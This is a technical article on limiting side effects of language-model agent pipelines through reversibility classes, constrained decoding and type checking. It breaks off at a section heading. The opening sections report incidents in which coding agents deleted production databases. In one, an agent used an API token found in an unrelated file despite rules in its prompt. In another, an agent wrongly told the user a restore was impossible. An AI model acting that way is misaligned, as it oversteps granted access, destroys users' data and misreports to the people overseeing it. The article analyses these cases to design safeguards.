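# Controlling the Side Effects of Language Model Pipelines: Decoding Constraints, Tool Calls and Verified Execution

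## What counts as a side effect, and where a pipeline can control it

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete a file, move money or send a message by itself. Programs around the model read its output, look for requests in an agreed format and carry them out. The model and these programs together form a pipeline, which people often call an agent. A side effect is any change the pipeline makes to state outside the model's own text, such as a file, a database row, a payment or somebody's inbox. Controlling side effects means restricting which changes can happen and being able to detect or undo the wrong ones. Most of the methods come from older parts of computer science (grammars, type systems, access control, database transactions, program verification), because the programs that carry out the changes are ordinary software, even though the model is not.

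### The PocketOS deletion

A short piece of generated text can have serious side effects. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane reports that a coding agent deleted his company's live database and its backups with a single request that took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It then found an API token (a string that lets whoever presents it issue commands) in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway, the company that hosted the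 database, a command to delete a storage volume containing live customer data.

Crane complains mainly about missing safeguards. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and nothing checked whether the volume belonged to staging or production. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could be used to issue any command to Railway, including deletion. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so one command deleted both.

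In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and concedes much of this. A deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion through Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours. He disagrees about the tokens, pointing out that Railway did offer narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, though he grants that the interface did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging might have been enough here. But these narrower tokens restrict where a command may act, and Crane also wanted tokens that restrict which commands can be run.

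Reports differ on how much data survived. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when PocketOS was running from a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine also reported that data from recent months "could not be fully recovered". In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane and cites Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who both later said that the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite. Neither man is an independent source, but Crane had been publicly attacking Railway that same weekend, so their agreement is some evidence that the recovery succeeded. The outage still lasted more than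 30 hours (Euronews, 2026), and restoring the data could not undo the disruption to rental firms that Saturday morning.

Other companies have been less lucky. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab in July, Antipov (2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

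### From prompt to effect

Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* uses fewer than 350 lines of code to build the few parts needed to get from a prompt to a deleted volume.

The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, it computes a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for every token that could come next. The decoder picks one and appends it, and the model computes again, until the text is complete. The parser, which is ordinary code, then searches the text for a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. If there is one, the execution layer looks up the named function, called the tool, and runs it. The tool may query a database or contact a payment service. The external state can change only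 at this step. The execution layer adds the tool's result to the text and the cycle starts over. The scaffold is the program that builds the prompts, parses the output and runs the tools.

Educated Guesswork's example is a toy thermostat with two tools, one to read a room's temperature and one to turn on the heat. The example is most useful for its small mistakes. When the user asked for the temperature without naming a room, the model filled in "living room". The heating tool's definition listed the room as a required argument, but the model called the tool with no arguments. The execution layer ran the call anyway because no code checked it against the definition. The tool then returned "The heat is now on", although it was a stub not connected to a heater.

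A trace is the ordered record of tool calls, arguments and results in one run. The thermostat's trace contains a successful heating call even though no heat was produced. Judging a pipeline by its traces alone therefore means trusting the tools to report correctly.

### Four classes of effect

How bad a wrong effect is depends a lot on whether somebody can take it back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions on this basis into four classes:

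- A read-only action leaves the external state as it was. Reading a file and querying a database are examples.
- A reversible action $a$ has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$. Running $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing: $exec(a^{-1}) \circ exec(a) \equiv id$.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action, the compensation, brings the state to one that is acceptable.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

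This section uses "read-only" for the class that *Revisable by Design* calls "idempotent". Programmers normally call an operation idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting an order's status to "closed" is idempotent in that sense, but it is not read-only. The idea behind the paper's classes goes back to sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 for long-running database jobs. In a saga, each step has a compensating step that runs if a later step fails.

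Other papers classify actions differently. *POLAR* (2026) starts from planning theory, where an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state, and derives a graded score instead of classes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) puts all changes that someone can correct later into a single "write" class, which merges the reversible with the compensable. That may be enough for a calendar, but the difference matters for money, since a second payment can offset a first one without erasing it. The same paper has a good test for irreversibility, which judges an action by its consequence and not its mechanism. An email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as irreversible because the recipient has read it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also cites a public registry of such classes for agent actions, by Waghmare.

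A tool's class depends on how the tool is configured, so its name is a poor guide. Deleting a Railway volume through the dashboard was reversible for 48 hours, but the same deletion through the API had no undo, and the data survived in a backup that the customer could not see. The model's own statements are also a poor guide. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database and told him that a restore was impossible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that Replit's checkpoints reversed the deletion. The people who build a tool therefore have to determine its class and record it where the scaffold can read it.

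Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the actions were irreversible, such as sending messages to outside recipients. If that holds for a given pipeline, a slow, careful check on those few calls is practical.

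### The refund assistant

In an invented example, a shop runs a refund assistant. The model reads customers' messages, and the scaffold offers it four tools, one for each class.

| Tool | What it does | Class | What can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | Looks up the items, price and status of an order | Read-only | Nothing to take back |
| edit_ledger | Changes a row in the shop's internal accounts | Reversible | Writing the old value back |
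| issue_refund | Pays money to the customer's card | Compensable | A new charge, which may fail and leaves two entries on the statement |
| send_email | Sends the customer a message | Irreversible | Nothing; an apology is another email |

Suppose a customer reports that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. In a good run, the trace shows a call to get_order, which returns one lamp, 40 euros, delivered. It then shows calls to issue_refund for 40 euros, edit_ledger to record the refund, and send_email to confirm it.

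Each label in the table depends on conditions. The ledger edit is reversible only if the execution layer saved the old value first. In an interview with IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends leaving critical operations to fixed scripts that can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. Even then, restoring the row does not correct a tax return if an accountant has already copied the wrong figure into it. The refund is harder to take back because the money has left the shop. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik makes this point about bank transfers and anything outside a company.

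One action can also change the class of another during a run. Once send_email has promised the customer 40 euros, charging the card again to reverse the refund no longer produces an acceptable state, so the refund is no longer usefully compensable.

### Where control can act

A control can act at four points along the path, with different information available at each. While the model generates text, a control has access to the tokens so far and the candidates for the next one, and can exclude some candidates (token masking). This can force the refund amount to be a number, but it cannot determine whether 40 is the right number. Before a call runs, a monitor has access to the complete call, the trace so far and anything it looks up in the external state, so it can compare the 40 euros with the price of the lamp. While the call runs, a control has access to the tool's actual operations, such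 as the files it opens and the addresses it contacts, and can stop a tool that does more than its description states. After the call has run, a control has access to the result and the changed state, and can reverse the change if the change's class allows it. Transactions delay making a change final so that the result can be checked first.

*Cordon* (2026) sorts existing mechanisms more finely, into five stages, with a separate one for checks just before effects leave the pipeline. It also notes that early stages can block an effect before it does any damage, while later stages can inspect more of the real behaviour but may come too late. A late check is often good enough for edit_ledger, but it is useless for send_email unless the scaffold holds the message until the check is done.

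In the PocketOS case, a confirmation step or a token with narrower permissions would have applied before the deletion ran. Railway's 48-hour delay applies afterwards, as did the offsite backup. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

### What "formal" means

PocketOS did have rules against this sort of action, in instructions that Cursor and the company's own project files placed in the model's prompt. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a text that quoted one of them: never run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. (Git is a program that keeps the history of a code base.) The text, which newspapers called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because, as Live Science points out, a model generates such a statement from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The quoted rule concerns git commands, and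 the deletion was a web request to Railway. A colleague would say the rule covered the deletion in spirit, but no program could have determined that from the wording.

A formal control consists of a rule with exact semantics, a mechanism that enforces the rule, and a statement of the assumptions under which the mechanism works. Exact semantics means that for every possible trace there is a definite answer to whether it breaks the rule. For the refund assistant, one such rule is that refunds on an order never exceed its price. Write $R_i(o)$ for the sum of all refunds on order $o$ within the first $i$ calls of the trace. The rule is then

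$$R_i(o) \le \text{price}(o) \quad \text{for every order } o \text{ and every step } i.$$

The mechanism is a check in the execution layer that adds the proposed amount to the earlier refunds and blocks the call if the sum is too high. The assumptions are that the database holds the right price and all earlier refunds, that issue_refund pays exactly the amount in its argument, that two calls cannot pass the check at the same moment, and that no other route leads to the payment service. The trusted base is the set of components that must work for these assumptions and the check to hold. Under these assumptions, the rule holds whatever text the model produces. This follows by induction, since the rule holds before the first call, when the sum is zero, and the check blocks any call that would break it.

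The assumption about other routes failed at Railway. Abdelwahab describes a dashboard that delays deletions and has a person review changes before they take effect, but the agent never used it. The agent had a token from a file and an older API endpoint that did not delay deletions.

An instruction in a prompt enters at the start of the path as more text. It changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow but leaves every tool call possible. Crane states that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". They are still useful because they are easy to add, they cover situations nobody thought to formalise, and a developer can measure how often a pipeline follows them. But a rate of 99 per cent describes only the tested runs, and the next customer may write something that no test contained.

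The same policy can be written as a prompt instruction or as a formal rule. The system prompt in *Small agents should know what their tools do* includes an instruction to confirm before any irreversible action. This becomes a formal rule once every tool has a label for its class and the execution layer blocks any irreversible call that lacks a recorded confirmation from a person. Each label needs only a field for the effect, a flag for idempotence and a pattern for the data that the tool touches. A formal rule checks only the conditions written into it, so the rule on refund totals permits a 40-euro refund for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition.

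## Restricting the model's output to a grammar or schema

Token masking acts earliest, while the model is still writing the tool call. In constrained decoding, the mask excludes every token that would break a grammar or schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and value types that structured data must have.

Suppose the schema for issue_refund requires a four-digit order number and an amount with up to four digits before the decimal point and up to two after it. The model writes the arguments in JSON, so the correct arguments for the broken lamp are `{"order": "4417", "amount": 40}`.

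### The masking step

Let $L$ be the set of complete texts that the grammar permits, and $\mathcal{V}$ the model's vocabulary. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the permitted tokens after a prefix $x$ as those that can still lead to a text in $L$:

$$c(x) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} \mid xvy \in L \text{ for some text } y \,\}$$

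The prefix does not have to be valid JSON yet, only completable. Generation then repeats five steps:

1. The model computes a score $\ell(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary.
2. The decoding engine, which is ordinary code, works out $c(x)$.
3. The engine sets the score of every other token to minus infinity.
4. The decoder turns scores into probabilities, $q(v) = e^{\ell(v)} / \sum_w e^{\ell(w)}$. An excluded token gets probability zero, and the others grow in proportion until they sum to 1.
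5. The decoder samples a token and appends it, and the engine updates its position in the grammar.

The token that ends the text becomes available only when the prefix is itself a complete text in $L$.

Suppose the model has written `{"order": "4417", "amount": ` and only six tokens have any noticeable probability.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
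| `40` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.77 |
| `"` | 0.25 | No, it starts a string | 0 |
| `39` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.15 |
| `€` | 0.08 | No | 0 |
| `400` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.08 |
| `full` | 0.02 | No | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.65, so each one's probability rises by a factor of 1/0.65. That includes `400`, a refund of ten times the price. The mask rules out amounts that are not numbers, but it makes the wrong numbers more likely by the same factor as the right one.

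### Automata and grammars

To find $c(x)$, the engine needs a compact record of what the prefix permits next. A finite automaton is enough for exactly the patterns that regular expressions describe. It has a fixed number of states, reads one character at a time and moves to a new state after each. For the amount, the states record how many digits have appeared and whether there has been a decimal point. A character is permitted if the automaton can still reach an accepting state after reading it.

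An automaton with a fixed number of states can't handle JSON in general, because objects can nest to any depth and it can't keep track of an unlimited number of unclosed braces. A context-free grammar describes this nesting with rules that refer to each other: an object consists of braces around pairs, a pair contains a value, and a value may be an object. A pushdown automaton can recognize such a grammar because it has a stack as well as states. It pushes a symbol onto the stack when a nested part begins and pops it when the part ends. The schema for issue_refund is flat, so it doesn't need a stack. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a small example of a grammar constraint in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*: right after an opening brace, the only valid next characters are a quotation mark, which starts a key, and a closing brace, which makes the object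 empty.

Some grammars allow several readings of the same prefix. Many engines therefore use an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all partly matched rules and how far each has matched. It can process any context-free grammar, but in the worst case its running time grows with the cube of the text's length.

The model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. Sun and colleagues give the example of the JSON string "I am Van", whose opening and closing quotation marks may belong to different tokens. In the refund call, the single token `0}` would finish the number and close the object. The engine therefore has to follow each token through the grammar character by character, or work out beforehand which grammar symbols each token could produce. Bugs are common in this step. Some tokenizers split one Unicode character over several tokens, which was one reason valid text failed in the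 tests of parser stack classification.

### How masking distorts probabilities

The mask permits any token that can lead to a valid completion, even if the model assigns that completion a very low probability, so masking can change the output a lot.

Suppose the model's reply begins with "refund" with probability 0.9 and with "escalate" (pass the case to a person) with probability 0.1. The grammar permits both words, but after "refund" it permits only one continuation, which has probability 0.01 under the model, while after "escalate" it permits anything the model might write. The mask removes nothing at the first step, so "refund" keeps its probability of 0.9. At the step after "refund", the mask removes 99 per cent of the probability and scales the remaining 0.01 up to 1. Masked decoding therefore produces a refund in 90 per cent of cases.

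Exact conditioning means sampling from the model's own distribution over complete texts, restricted to the valid ones. The model writes a valid refund with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and a valid escalation with probability $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the share of refunds is

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 0.083.$$

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the general formula. Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the unmasked model, starting from prefix $x$, ends up with a valid text. The exact probability of the next token is then

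$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}.$$

Masking leaves out $h$, so the two distributions agree only if $h(xv)$ is the same for every permitted token. Alpay and Senturk also show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most $\log \Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the ratio of the largest $h(xv)$ to the smallest. In the refund example $\Gamma$ is 100, so the bound is about 4.6, and the actual divergence is about 1.9. They also bound the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Gamma}$, but this is about 1.5 here, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1.

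Whether exact conditioning is better than masking depends on why the permitted continuation was improbable. If the model was about to write "refund is not possible for this order", masking turns a refusal into a payment, and the shop would want exact conditioning's shift towards "escalate". If the model was just more likely to write "€40" than "40", exact conditioning makes a refund unlikely because of a currency sign. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a scaffold can still get a useful warning by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step. A removal of 99 per cent means that the model would almost certainly have written something the grammar does not allow.

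### Sampling-based corrections

The simplest exact method lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid texts. About one attempt in nine succeeds in the refund example, but with long texts and strict grammars the wait can become impractically long.

Importance sampling keeps the mask and corrects the probabilities afterwards. It weights each finished text by multiplying together the total probability that the permitted tokens had at each step before renormalisation. A refund gets the weight $1 \times 0.01$ and an escalation the weight $1 \times 1$. Out of 100 masked samples, the 90 refunds have a total weight of 0.9 and the 10 escalations a total of 10, so choosing in proportion to weight gives a refund with the correct probability, $0.9/10.9 \approx 0.083$. With only ten samples, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is an escalation, in which case weighting cannot correct the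 result. Sequential Monte Carlo applies weights while the texts are still incomplete, dropping low-weight texts and duplicating high-weight ones. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead estimates the missing factor $h$ to guide generation. Other methods revise the prefix when a conflict appears later.

These methods all require extra generation, and they don't always improve the results. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using about ten times the computation of greedy masked decoding (always taking the most probable permitted token). When the model recognised names in text, both methods helped, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.43 to 0.51 and 0.58 respectively. When it translated English into glosses, the written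 labels for signs in a sign language, both did worse than greedy decoding, with BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 0.30 and 0.24 against 0.34. The versions tested also scored candidates for faithfulness to the input, so the results don't isolate the effect of exact conditioning. They still make it doubtful that getting closer to the model's own distribution is worth the extra computation by default.

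### Decoding engines and their speeds

A naive engine tests every token in the vocabulary at each step, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Most of the engineering has gone into avoiding this. Outlines (2023) compiles regular expressions and schemas into finite automata and reuses the results. XGrammar (2024) adds a stack to the automaton and calculates in advance, for each position in the grammar, which tokens are always acceptable and which never are. Only the few tokens whose status depends on the stack need a check during generation.

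XGrammar does this work before the first token, which suits a fixed format. Agents are harder to serve because each request may offer a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated such requests with 1,908 tool definitions. When each of 100 requests drew its tools at random, no two shared a complete grammar, but the share of grammar parts that recurred rose from 25 per cent with ten tools per request to 96 per cent with 500. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of a grammar and reuses them across requests. It also postpones most of the calculation until generation reaches the part that needs it.

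For tool calls, XGrammar-2 switches between free text and schema enforcement. It allows any text until a registered tag appears, such as the one that opens a call to issue_refund. It then enforces the schema for that tool's arguments and returns to free text after them. Because enforcement starts only after a tag, if the scaffold's parser also accepts calls in a looser format, the model can write one in free-text mode and the engine won't enforce the schema on it.

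Parser stack classification does almost all its work before generation starts. It relies on a proof that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly those stacks on which the parser would accept the token. Preprocessing merges these automata into one, which assigns every possible stack to a class with a precomputed mask. During generation, the engine reads the stack once and looks up the mask, so the time per token does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. The method works only for deterministic grammars, where the parser never has to follow two readings at once, but these include most programming languages and JSON schemas.

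Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, speed up constrained decoding by shrinking the vocabulary the engine has to handle. Many tokens are interchangeable under a grammar. For example, wherever one ordinary word can appear inside a string, thousands of others can too. Their program CFGzip groups such tokens and passes the engine one representative of each group, which leaves the output byte-for-byte unchanged. This reduces Llama's 128,256 tokens to about 255 groups for JSON schemas and to 3,095 for C++.

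| Engine | Preparation | Cost per token | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | Over 1,000 ms for a set of tools | Low on tool-calling formats | Compiles the whole set again when it changes |
| XGrammar-2 | About 10 ms for a set of tools | Low for JSON, high for complex grammars | Switches grammars at a tag and reuses parts |
| Parser stack classification | About 28 s for a JSON schema with Llama 3, up to 1.3 hours for SQL | 2.2 to 2.6 microseconds | Practical if the tools rarely change |
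| CFGzip with XGrammar-2 | 0.3 to 0.5 s for a JSON schema, up to 1.8 s for C++ | 9 to 45 times less overhead than XGrammar-2 alone on complex grammars | Pays off when requests share a grammar |

The figures come from different machines and workloads, mostly from the engines' own developers, and some conflict. In the XGrammar-2 paper, Li and colleagues measured more than 1,000 microseconds per token for the rival engine llguidance on Llama's tool-calling format, and found XGrammar fast. In the paper on parser stack classification, Li and colleagues measured about 72 microseconds for llguidance on JSON schemas and over 26,000 for XGrammar. The second test used a script from the benchmark MaskBench to convert the schemas into grammars, which may have suited one engine better than the other. Anyone choosing an engine should probably time it on their own schemas.

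Sullivan and Koller come closest to an outside test of XGrammar-2. They confirmed that it adds little time on JSON, but found it 7 to 9 times slower than unmasked generation on Bython, a variant of Python with braces instead of indentation. The slowdown grows when a server processes requests in batches, because every request in a batch waits for the slowest mask. In batches of eight, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 took 44.5 seconds per Bython task with XGrammar-2, 0.59 seconds with CFGzip added, and 0.25 seconds without a mask.

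The refund assistant has four tools with small, fixed schemas, so any of these engines would work. A 28-second preparation is acceptable if it happens once, when the shop installs the system, but it would be impractical for an agent that receives a new set of tools with every request.

### Why equivalent grammars differ in cost

Two grammars that describe exactly the same texts can require very different amounts of computation from the engine, depending on how their rules are written. Alpay and Senturk prove that such grammars produce identical masks, because whether a prefix can be completed depends only on the set of valid texts.

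Two grammars can define the same set of texts, such as all texts made of the letters a and b, but require different amounts of parsing work. One grammar defines such a text as a letter followed by another such text, or as nothing. Each prefix then has only one parse, and each new letter takes constant work. The other grammar defines a nonempty text as a single letter, or as two nonempty texts in a row. Under this grammar, a text of ten letters has 4,862 different parse trees. A parser that keeps all parses, even in compressed form, has to add $t(t-1)/2$ new ways of splitting the text when letter number $t$ arrives. The hundredth letter therefore requires 4,950 additions, even though the next letter can always be either a or b.

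The result is a lower bound only for engines that preserve every parse, which computing a mask does not require. It is still a good reason to avoid ambiguous rules when writing a grammar. Advice on the direction of recursion depends more on the engine. Sullivan and Koller note that Earley parsers run in linear time on a class of grammars that excludes right-recursive ones (where a rule refers to itself at its end), while the transformers-cfg engine cannot process left-recursive rules.

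### Strict formats and the quality of the answer

A common objection to constrained decoding is that a strict format harms reasoning. Tuccio and colleagues cite Tam and colleagues (2024) and Banerjee and colleagues (2025) for the more general warning that valid output may still have the wrong meaning. A strict format could harm reasoning in two ways. First, a language model does part of its reasoning in the text it writes, so if the format requires the refund amount straight away, the model must commit to a number before it has written anything about the order. Second, the distortion described above can leave greedy decoding with only a bad continuation. In an illustration by Tuccio and colleagues, the grammar forbids "great" and "huge", the words the model would most likely have written next. Greedy decoding then picks "real", the most probable word left, which can only be followed by "disaster",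 although the grammar would also have allowed the correct "major success".

Sullivan and Koller measured how often three models gave a functionally correct answer with and without a mask. The table shows the percentages for JSON and for Bython.

| Model | JSON, no mask | JSON, mask | Bython, no mask | Bython, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 13.9 | 73.7 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
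| Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.5 | 74.7 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 80.2 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 46.9 |

Masks helped a great deal when the model did not know the format or did not keep to it. They changed little for models that already wrote good JSON, though Qwen3 lost 1.8 points, which is only about two of the 100 JSON queries in the test. In the tests of parser stack classification, schema masks improved the results of every model. The smallest, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, gained the most, going from 28 to 57 per cent of JSON answers correct on the first attempt. These results do not settle the dispute about reasoning, because filling in a JSON object from a description takes few intermediate steps and the models are small by current standards.

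One reply to the objection is to let the model reason in free text and constrain only the answer. XGrammar-2 supports this with tag switching, which also works with OpenAI's Harmony format, where a tag marks each passage as reasoning or output and each kind can have its own grammar. In the refund assistant, the model could first write that the lamp cost 40 euros and arrived broken, and then open the call. The extra tokens take time and cost money, and no rule forces the amount in the call to match the one in the reasoning. Still, this approach is easy to adopt and removes the first mechanism almost entirely, so it seems the sensible default for any call whose arguments take some thought. It does not remove the traps, because the mask still applies inside the call.

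Tuccio and colleagues' method, GrammarRL, instead trains the model under the grammar. It needs inputs but no correct answers. For each input, the model writes three masked samples, and beam search, which follows several candidate texts in parallel, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each candidate two scores. The direct score is the average log-probability of the candidate given the input. The reverse score is the average log-probability of the input given the candidate, which is high if the candidate preserves the input's information. Both scores use unmasked probabilities, because renormalising over the permitted tokens would hide how unlikely they were. Training then makes candidates with above-average scores more probable and penalises drift from the original model.

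Each score offsets weaknesses in the other. Training on the direct score alone favours bland outputs with little information about the input, and in some settings training on either score alone left the model worse than before. Training on both improved on greedy masked decoding in all nine combinations of three tasks and three model sizes (one to eight billion parameters), by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain was on gloss translation with the smallest model, where BLEU rose from 0.34 to 0.57. Beam search on the untrained model was still better at recognising names, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.79 for the largest model. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their error margins do not include variation between training runs.

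GrammarRL's tasks were translation, classification and name recognition, so it addresses the traps more than the lack of room for reasoning. Changing the grammar also requires retraining, which rules GrammarRL out for agents whose tools vary by request. It could suit a small model that always fills in the same few schemas.

### Truncation and dead ends

Masking guarantees a valid text only if generation finishes. Before that, the output is a prefix of a valid text, and a program that requires complete JSON will reject it. Sullivan and Koller stopped generation after 500 tokens, so their masked models' output often failed the syntax check. With gpt-oss, only 72 per cent of the masked Bython programs passed.

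A bounded schema solves this problem completely. If the grammar for the issue_refund arguments also fixes the spacing, the longest valid text has 36 characters. Every token adds at least one character, so the model must finish within 37 tokens, including the one that ends the text. The length is unbounded if the grammar allows unlimited white space, as JSON does, or a free-text field with no maximum length. Length limits used to be slow to prepare because the engine built a separate mask for every possible count. XGrammar-2 compresses these repetitions, which cut the average preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds in its developers' tests.

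A dead end is a prefix after which no token is permitted. An exact mask prevents dead ends because $c(x)$, by definition, admits only tokens that keep the text completable. Engines that approximate the mask can reach them. SynCode, for example, considers only the first two grammar symbols of each token, which is faster but lets some invalid tokens through.

A schema can also leave the model with no correct way to continue. If the grammar requires a call to issue_refund and the customer never gave an order number, the mask will still force the model to output four digits, which it will have to make up. The thermostat agent in *Let's build a tool-using agent* filled in "living room" even though no grammar forced it to. Every grammar for tool calls should therefore allow an alternative to the call, such as asking the customer a question or escalating to a person.

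### What a completed call guarantees

Once the model has completed a masked call to issue_refund, the call has a four-digit order number and an amount in digits, whatever the customer wrote. This holds if the grammar matches its author's intent, the engine computes the mask correctly, and the scaffold's parser reads the same format that the engine enforced. The engine is therefore part of the trusted base, and engines have bugs. In the tests of parser stack classification, most engines handled over 99 per cent of the samples correctly, but Formatron, the engine by Sun and colleagues, handled only 67 per cent of the SQL queries correctly. Sullivan and Koller report that llguidance rejected valid C++. Rejecting valid text only lowers quality, but accepting invalid text breaks the guarantee, so the execution layer should check the finished call against the schema again, which takes almost no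 time.

The guarantee does not cover whether the arguments are correct. With the mask, gpt-oss produced valid JSON every time in Sullivan and Koller's test, but nearly one answer in five was still wrong. The same masking step can enforce richer rules, on the types in a program, the form of an edit or the calls that a policy allows, provided the engine can work out which tokens can still lead to a valid output. The schema for issue_refund contains no such rules, so a refund of 400 euros on order 4471 satisfies it even though the order belongs to a different customer.

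## Enforcing types and program meaning during generation

Generated programs often contain errors that a grammar can't detect. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models write TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and found that only 6 per cent of the compilation errors were syntax errors. The type checker, which tests whether each value is used in a way its type allows, reported the other 94 per cent. Some agents call their tools by writing short programs, so such mistakes can cause side effects.

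### What a context-free grammar cannot express

A context-free grammar has one rule for variable names, which permits the same names wherever a name can occur. The rule can require letters and digits, but it can't require that an earlier line declared the name. The engine could push the letters of a declared name onto its stack, but the last letter would end up on top, and the engine would have to discard all the others to compare the first. A single stack can therefore check that a word is followed by its mirror image, but not that it is followed by a copy, as it is when a program uses a variable it has declared. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) gives another example of the limit. A context-free grammar can require some a's, then some b's, then some c's, but not equal numbers of each.

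A grammar alone can't enforce the rule "this order belongs to this customer", because the information needed to check it is in the shop's database, not in the text of the call. The scaffold first has to look up the customer's orders and write them into the grammar as the permitted values.

### Checking an unfinished program

An ordinary type checker can't guide the decoder because it judges complete programs. Suppose `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. After the prefix `parseInt(num`, closing the parenthesis immediately causes a type error, but continuing with `.toString()` does not. As with a grammar, the decoder has to determine whether the prefix has a valid completion. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this question is undecidable in general (no algorithm answers it correctly in every case), even for properties that are easy to check on a finished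 program.

Practical checkers therefore either accept some invalid programs or reject some valid ones. A sound checker accepts no invalid program, and a complete checker rejects no valid one. For prefixes, soundness means that every prefix the checker accepts has at least one valid completion, and completeness means that the checker accepts every prefix that has one.

Nagy and colleagues also show that the decoder can be sound even if its prefix check is not, as long as it ends with a sound check of the finished program. The prefix check then only saves time, by stopping generation early for programs that can no longer pass the final check.

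### Type-constrained generation

Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton whose states record the variables declared so far, their types and the current function's return type. Every state it can reach has some continuation that leads to a well-typed program.

The difficult part is determining what an unfinished expression can still become. The engine searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. From "number", the member `.toString` leads to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". The engine therefore permits `.toString` after `num`. Some operations produce increasingly complex types, so the search must skip most types more complex than the start and the goal. The checker remains sound but is incomplete, because it rejects the few valid programs that need the skipped types.

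The engine also draws one token at a time from the model's distribution and checks it, rather than computing a full mask. If the token fails, the engine sets its probability to zero and draws again, which gives the same distribution as masking. With the smallest model, the first token passed 99.4 per cent of the time. When Mündler and colleagues checked the whole vocabulary at every step, every task ran past the five-minute limit.

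They tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote new programs or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP. Perfect syntax would have reduced these errors by 9 and 5 per cent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5 per cent for new programs and 5 per cent for translations (relative to the unconstrained share). It rose by 37 per cent for repairs of programs that didn't compile. The median generation time rose by 39 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP.

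These results make the method look slightly better than it is. The engine supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the failures with constraints. A valid program that used an unsupported feature could therefore never count against the method.

Many of the remaining errors came from programs that never finished. In one case, CodeLlama 34B was about to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The constraint forced a different token, so the model wrote `.toString` and then kept adding string operations without ending the expression.

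### ChopChop

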